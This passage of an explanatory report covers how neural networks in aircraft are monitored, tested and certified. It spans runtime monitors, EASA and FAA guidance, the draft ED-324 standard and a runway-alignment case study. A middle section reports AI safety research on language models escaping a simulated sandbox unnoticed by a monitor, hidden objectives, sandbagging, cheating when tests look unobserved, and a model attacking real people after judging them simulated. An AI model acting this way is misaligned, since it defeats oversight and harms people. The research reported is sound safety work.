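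An advantage of checking the whole system is that the monitor works the same way whatever caused the network to go wrong, whether a gap in the training data or an undetectable backdoor.

In the taxiing demonstration with networks trained only on morning or only on afternoon images, the system estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line using satellite positioning, conventional image processing and measured acceleration. It used the estimate with the highest confidence and could command the aircraft to slow down or stop.

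Slowing the aircraft gives the network more time to recover and avoids unnecessary stops. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres a second, heads towards the runway's edge at an angle of 10 degrees, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop and moves 4.3 metres sideways in that distance, so the monitor must act while the aircraft is more than 4.3 metres from the edge. At half the speed, the aircraft moves only 1.1 metres sideways, so the monitor can wait until it is closer to the edge.

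Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, also took part with Boeing in a flight demonstration of collision avoidance, in which a second aircraft acted as the intruder. A network and a conventional planner each proposed an escape route. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, checked whether each route would keep them far enough apart, and selected one. The scenarios included different angles of approach, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. The demonstration shows how the design works in flight, but Cofer's slides give no failure rate for the monitor.

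Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can when satellite positioning measures the quantity the monitor has to check. But a monitor that checks whether a detector has missed a pedestrian has to find the pedestrian itself, which is the task that required a network.

The difficulty is greater for language models that act as agents, because the monitor is often another language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), finds that many properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

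In one experiment, the institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model refused to try in 64% of the episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% overall. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

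### Looking for planted behaviour

Auditors can also examine a model for behaviour that its developers planted as an exercise. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to favour whatever it predicted the automatic graders used in training would reward, even if users wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this objective. Three found it, but the fourth, the only one without access to the weights and the training data, did not.

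Three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. Even if auditors find 75% of such hidden objectives and raise no false alarms, a clean audit proves little by itself. If one model in ten has a hidden objective, a clean audit lowers the probability that a given model has one from 10% to 2.7%. This calculation also applies only to objectives like the one the teams practised on.

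Other planted behaviour is harder to find. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of an exercise that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. The auditors could not reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from ordinary ones.

Taylor, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, says that auditors can usually find hidden goals that a model is aware of, but that this may become harder as models improve. The snow in the bear pictures is a different kind of problem, because a simple classifier is not aware of its own shortcuts.

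### When a model recognises a test

A statistical bound assumes that the component behaves the same way in testing as it would on the same kind of input in use. A pedestrian detector can distinguish testing from use only if the images differ. A language model may detect signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or a task that resembles a published benchmark, and these can change its answer.

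UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's tests of models before release. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of these tests, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it considers this and fails 10% of the time otherwise. At that 96% rate, testers would measure a failure rate of 0.4%. The failure rate in ordinary use would be 10% if the model never considered the question there.

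By the same reasoning, passing all 3,000 tests would support a failure rate of one in 40 instead of one in 1,000, because only about 120 of the tests would resemble use in this respect. Even that holds only if those 120 were otherwise typical.

The figure of 96% doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently. A model can consider the question without reaching a conclusion or changing its behaviour. The question might also come up often in ordinary use, in which case the tests would be less unusual than they seem. To find out whether the model's behaviour changes, researchers have to change what it believes and compare the results.

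*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that offered an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, cheating in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. A tester who had used only the prompt with the line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating without it by a factor of about five. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

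Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, also reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour rarer. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. However, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much.

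A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software that others would install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model dismisses the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

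## What evidence do certification rules and standards ask for?

A regulator has to approve or reject a component even though testing cannot show that the component has no unintended behaviour. Code coverage cannot fill that gap for a neural network, so regulators need other evidence.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare how the two main aviation regulators have looked for this evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes general guidance first, then approves applications under it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees on the evidence for each application with its manufacturer, and expects broader standards to follow from that experience.

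### Data, generalisation and robustness

EASA's approach, called learning assurance, requires developers to show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements on inputs that were not in its training data. The table lists the main properties they must demonstrate, with examples for a network that locates the runway in camera images.

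| Property | What developers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The data include every relevant condition in the operational design domain | Some images show a wet runway |
| Representativeness | Conditions occur about as often as in use | If a tenth of landings happen at night, so do about a tenth of the images |
| Generalisation | The error on new inputs stays within a stated bound | The network does nearly as well on images that it was not trained on |
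| Stability | Small changes to an input change the output only slightly | Sensor noise does not move the estimated centre line by metres |
| Robustness | Performance stays acceptable in unusual or adverse conditions | The network still finds the runway when low sun shines into the lens |

Completeness and representativeness can conflict, because a representative set contains very few images of rare conditions. Developers can test those conditions separately and weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

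EASA also wants developers to check that the network behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer, which is usually much smaller than the machines used to train it. In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) adds that the evidence should cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and that somebody must watch for declining performance after the component enters service.

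Guidance of this kind does not specify how to produce the evidence. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year research project on that question, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval). EASA managed the project, and Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out. The team studied methods for assessing generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of algorithms and trained models.

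Generalisation shows how much the choice of method matters. Learning theory can bound a network's failure rate using only its training images. If the weights take up *B* bits, the network is one of 2<sup>*B*</sup> that training could have produced. Training picks one that does well on the training images, much like a developer who tries 20 versions of a detector and keeps the best. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among all 2<sup>*B*</sup> networks gives the first of these bounds:

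```
from the training images:
    failure rate ≤ share of training images failed
                   + √((B × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 × number of training images))

from separate test images:
    failure rate ≤ share of test images failed
                   + √(ln 20 / (2 × number of test images))
```

With 179,327 training images, the first formula adds 38 percentage points to the observed failure rate of a tiny network with 2,290 weights and constants of 32 bits each. For the photograph classifier VGG-16, with about 138 million weights, it would add more than 9,000 points, which is useless because no failure rate exceeds 100%. With 26,396 test images, the second formula adds only 0.8 points for a network of any size.

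More refined theories give smaller numbers, but a separate test set is usually the practical choice, so developers can meet this objective with ordinary statistical testing. Both formulas assume that images are drawn independently from the distribution in use, so neither bound covers an airport that differs from those in the data.

### Rules that are still drafts

EASA published its first proposed regulation on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the comment period had ended in March and that EASA had not yet published its replies. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

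EASA handles early applications through special conditions, which are requirements for cases that the normal rules do not cover. The UK CAA does the same in its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, because it considers the existing specifications inadequate for machine learning.

Manufacturers are also waiting for a technical standard that could do for neural networks what DO-178C does for software. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards, have been developing it since 2019 as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, they were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned to publish the standard in June 2026. They missed that date, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The accompanying use cases are due in June 2027.

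The draft adds a stage between designing the whole system and writing its software. In this stage, engineers specify the learned component, prepare its data, and train and verify the network. They then implement it under the existing software standards. At Level C, DO-178C would therefore still require statement coverage of the program that runs the network, even though one test can achieve it.

In its presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee addresses unintended behaviour in a single line, promising a systematic approach to limiting it and development errors at the system level. Limiting unintended behaviour is a weaker aim than DO-178C's aim of confidence that there is none. The text of the presentation does not mention structural coverage.

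The FAA concentrates on the network that will be used in flight. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency expects manufacturers to set requirements for how closely the outputs match reference data, the expected error on new inputs, the statistical confidence in the results, and how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the inputs. The data must also cover all valid inputs.

The FAA defines intended behaviour as the network's output for inputs inside the operational design domain, and unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside that domain. Under this definition, an input filter can control much of the unintended behaviour. But suppose a classifier is meant to work in snow and labels a dog as a bear because there is snow in the image. This is an error but not unintended behaviour in the FAA's sense, even though no developer wanted the network to use snow as evidence of a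 bear.

The FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The project reviewed existing verification methods and run-time assurance between 2021 and 2024 and concluded that safety-critical use would require significant advances in assurance and certification.

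### How the evidence changes with criticality

Aviation grades a component by the worst effect its failure could have. The table shows how the demands change with the grade, using the usual limits for large aircraft and the 3/*n* rule for a test without failures.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Hours without failure to support the limit | Code coverage under DO-178C | Learned components under draft ED-324 |
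|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | MC/DC | Excluded |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Decision | Excluded |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Statement | Allowed |
| D | Minor | No strict limit | | None | Allowed |

The limits apply to the loss or malfunction of an aircraft function, not to each component, so redundancy can help meet them. EASA also excludes Levels A and B for now. A network must meet its assigned level in full, even if it is only a small part of a larger system.

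EASA also adjusts the evidence it asks for to the system's authority. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as treating authority and safety impact as separate criteria. A system that only suggests an action therefore faces different demands from one that acts with no person present. EASA may not require qualification for a tool used on the ground if someone verifies its output fully and independently.

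Collins Aerospace worked with the FAA on a Level D case, a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The company submitted the network's design and operational design domain, a description of the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. The FAA approved this as a means of showing compliance. The case was favourable because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice and because the older algorithm presumably gives engineers a reference answer for each test.

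### A runway network, from hazard to evidence

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine a much harder case in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report that the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown, possibly with no pilot to intervene. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed an input filter and a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

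The analysis starts with two hazards, losing the steering and steering incorrectly. Either could be catastrophic, so the system belongs to Level A. Paul and colleagues trace both hazards to the networks. A network might give a wrong answer because an image has noise or tilt that its training images lacked, or a changed sensor might produce unfamiliar images.

In the example requirements, the network must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway from each filtered image. Its training data must include all known variations that can affect its output, except deliberate attacks. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

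The requirement for the angle sets no maximum error, so no test result can show that the network meets it. Paul and colleagues do report accuracy on public images from a flight simulator. The table gives the mean squared error for distance and angle combined.

| Network trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning images | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon images | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
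| Overcast images | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night images | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all four conditions helps greatly, and it works better on night tests than training on night images alone. But the error at night is still four to six times as large as in the other conditions. The score combines a distance with an angle, so it does not show how many metres off the centre line the aircraft might be.

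The data are complete only when judged against a very short list of conditions. All 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images show the same runway through a camera on the right wing, and none of the four categories is rain, snow or fog. The images provide no direct evidence about the cameras on the nose and left wing. Even if every test image had met a stated limit and the images had been independent, they would support a claimed failure rate no lower than about one in 8,800 per image. Images taken one second apart are not independent, so the lowest rate the data could support would be higher.

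The architecture has to handle the errors that remain. The filter can stop an unfamiliar image from producing a wrong estimate, but the network then produces no estimate. If the same glare affects all three cameras, all three filters may reject their images. The aircraft would then lose its steering data, which is one of the catastrophic failures on the original list.

Comparing three estimates catches an error only if the networks disagree. If just two of them agree on a wrong position, the required alarm does not go off.

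The alarm's delay also matters. An aircraft rolling at 30 metres a second, two degrees off course, moves about one metre sideways each second. It drifts more than ten metres before the alarm if a cycle lasts a second, and about one metre if a cycle lasts a tenth of a second. The requirement does not specify the length of a cycle or what should happen after the alarm if nobody is on board.

Paul and colleagues address unintended behaviour using the Overarching Properties, three general claims that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving unconventional software. Intent means that the requirements capture what people want, and correctness means that the product meets those requirements. Innocuity means that any part of the product the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact.

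Paul and colleagues cannot identify such parts in a network, so they list every failure condition of the component and require a safeguard against each, either in the component or downstream of it. If the list is complete, no unacceptable impact can remain. They acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for systems like this one, and their example list is deliberately incomplete.

| Objective | Evidence or safeguard | What remains open |
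|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Tests on simulated images | A permitted error, other runways and weather, two of the three cameras |
| Robustness to noise and tilt | A requirement for varied training data | Test results |
| Safe response to unfamiliar images | Input filter | How to define an unfamiliar image |
| Safe response to a wrong estimate | Three cameras and a disagreement alarm | Shared errors, and the response without a pilot |
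| No harm from behaviour that nobody required | A safeguard for each listed failure | A complete list |
| A failure probability low enough for Level A | None | A way to quantify it |

Testing addresses only the risk in the first row, and it does not settle that risk without a permitted error. The filter and the three cameras are design measures that address the next risks, but Paul and colleagues do not report tests of either. Excluding Level A from the draft standard looks well justified in this case.

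### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

Standards for road vehicles also rely on a reasoned argument rather than a fixed test. ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when low sun dazzles a working camera. Developers classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce the known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk meets a criterion they have justified. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI components.

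The unknown hazardous scenarios are the closest match to unintended behaviour. Developers cannot list them, but they can estimate how often new kinds still appear. If 1,000 independently sampled scenarios include 20 kinds that each occur only once, a standard statistical estimate gives about a 2% chance that the next scenario will be of a new kind, but it does not measure how dangerous that scenario will be.

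UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. The developer must also monitor whether the assumptions behind it hold in use. Bezzecchi and colleagues list UL 4600 among the sources the ED-324 committee consulted. None of these three standards prescribes a failure rate for a network, and the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 likewise leaves robustness limits to developers.

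The EU's AI Act likewise sets no numerical limit. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime, and providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

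For aircraft and cars, the Act requires the EU to take these duties into account in its rules for each sector, rather than applying them directly. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 for this purpose.

### Impossible evidence and too much paperwork

Some of these rules arguably require evidence nobody can produce, such as a demonstration that a set of photographs is complete. Paul and colleagues list as unsolved problems how to test whether data are representative and how to quantify a network's failure probability. Regulators would need solutions to both problems before they could approve the runway system.

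Developers can meet a more modest version of the objectives by checking completeness against a written list of factors and bounding the failure rate on a separate test set. This evidence does not cover factors missing from the list, but it may be enough for a component whose failure has minor consequences. EASA and the standards committee have in effect accepted this limit by excluding Levels A and B.

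The opposite criticism is that the rules accept documents about the development process in place of measured failure rates. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has this concern about ED-324, because the draft emphasises how engineers develop a network more than how the finished network performs. The argument structure of Paul and colleagues has a similar weakness. It specifies what engineers must show but not how, so a well-structured argument could rely on poor tests.

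Aviation has relied on process evidence for decades because nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours. That reason is much weaker at Level C, where a hundred simulators running day and night could complete 300,000 hours in about four months, although the result would be only as good as the simulation. The draft standard therefore allows networks at the levels where their failure rates are easiest to measure.

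SAE International and EUROCAE could argue that their draft does consider performance, since it treats safety as meeting thresholds with an accepted error. Some process rules also make a measured rate more credible. For example, Paul and colleagues require the development and final qualification teams to use separate data. To turn the runway case into a measurable claim, they would also need to state a permitted error in metres and degrees, and count how often the network exceeds it on the qualification images.
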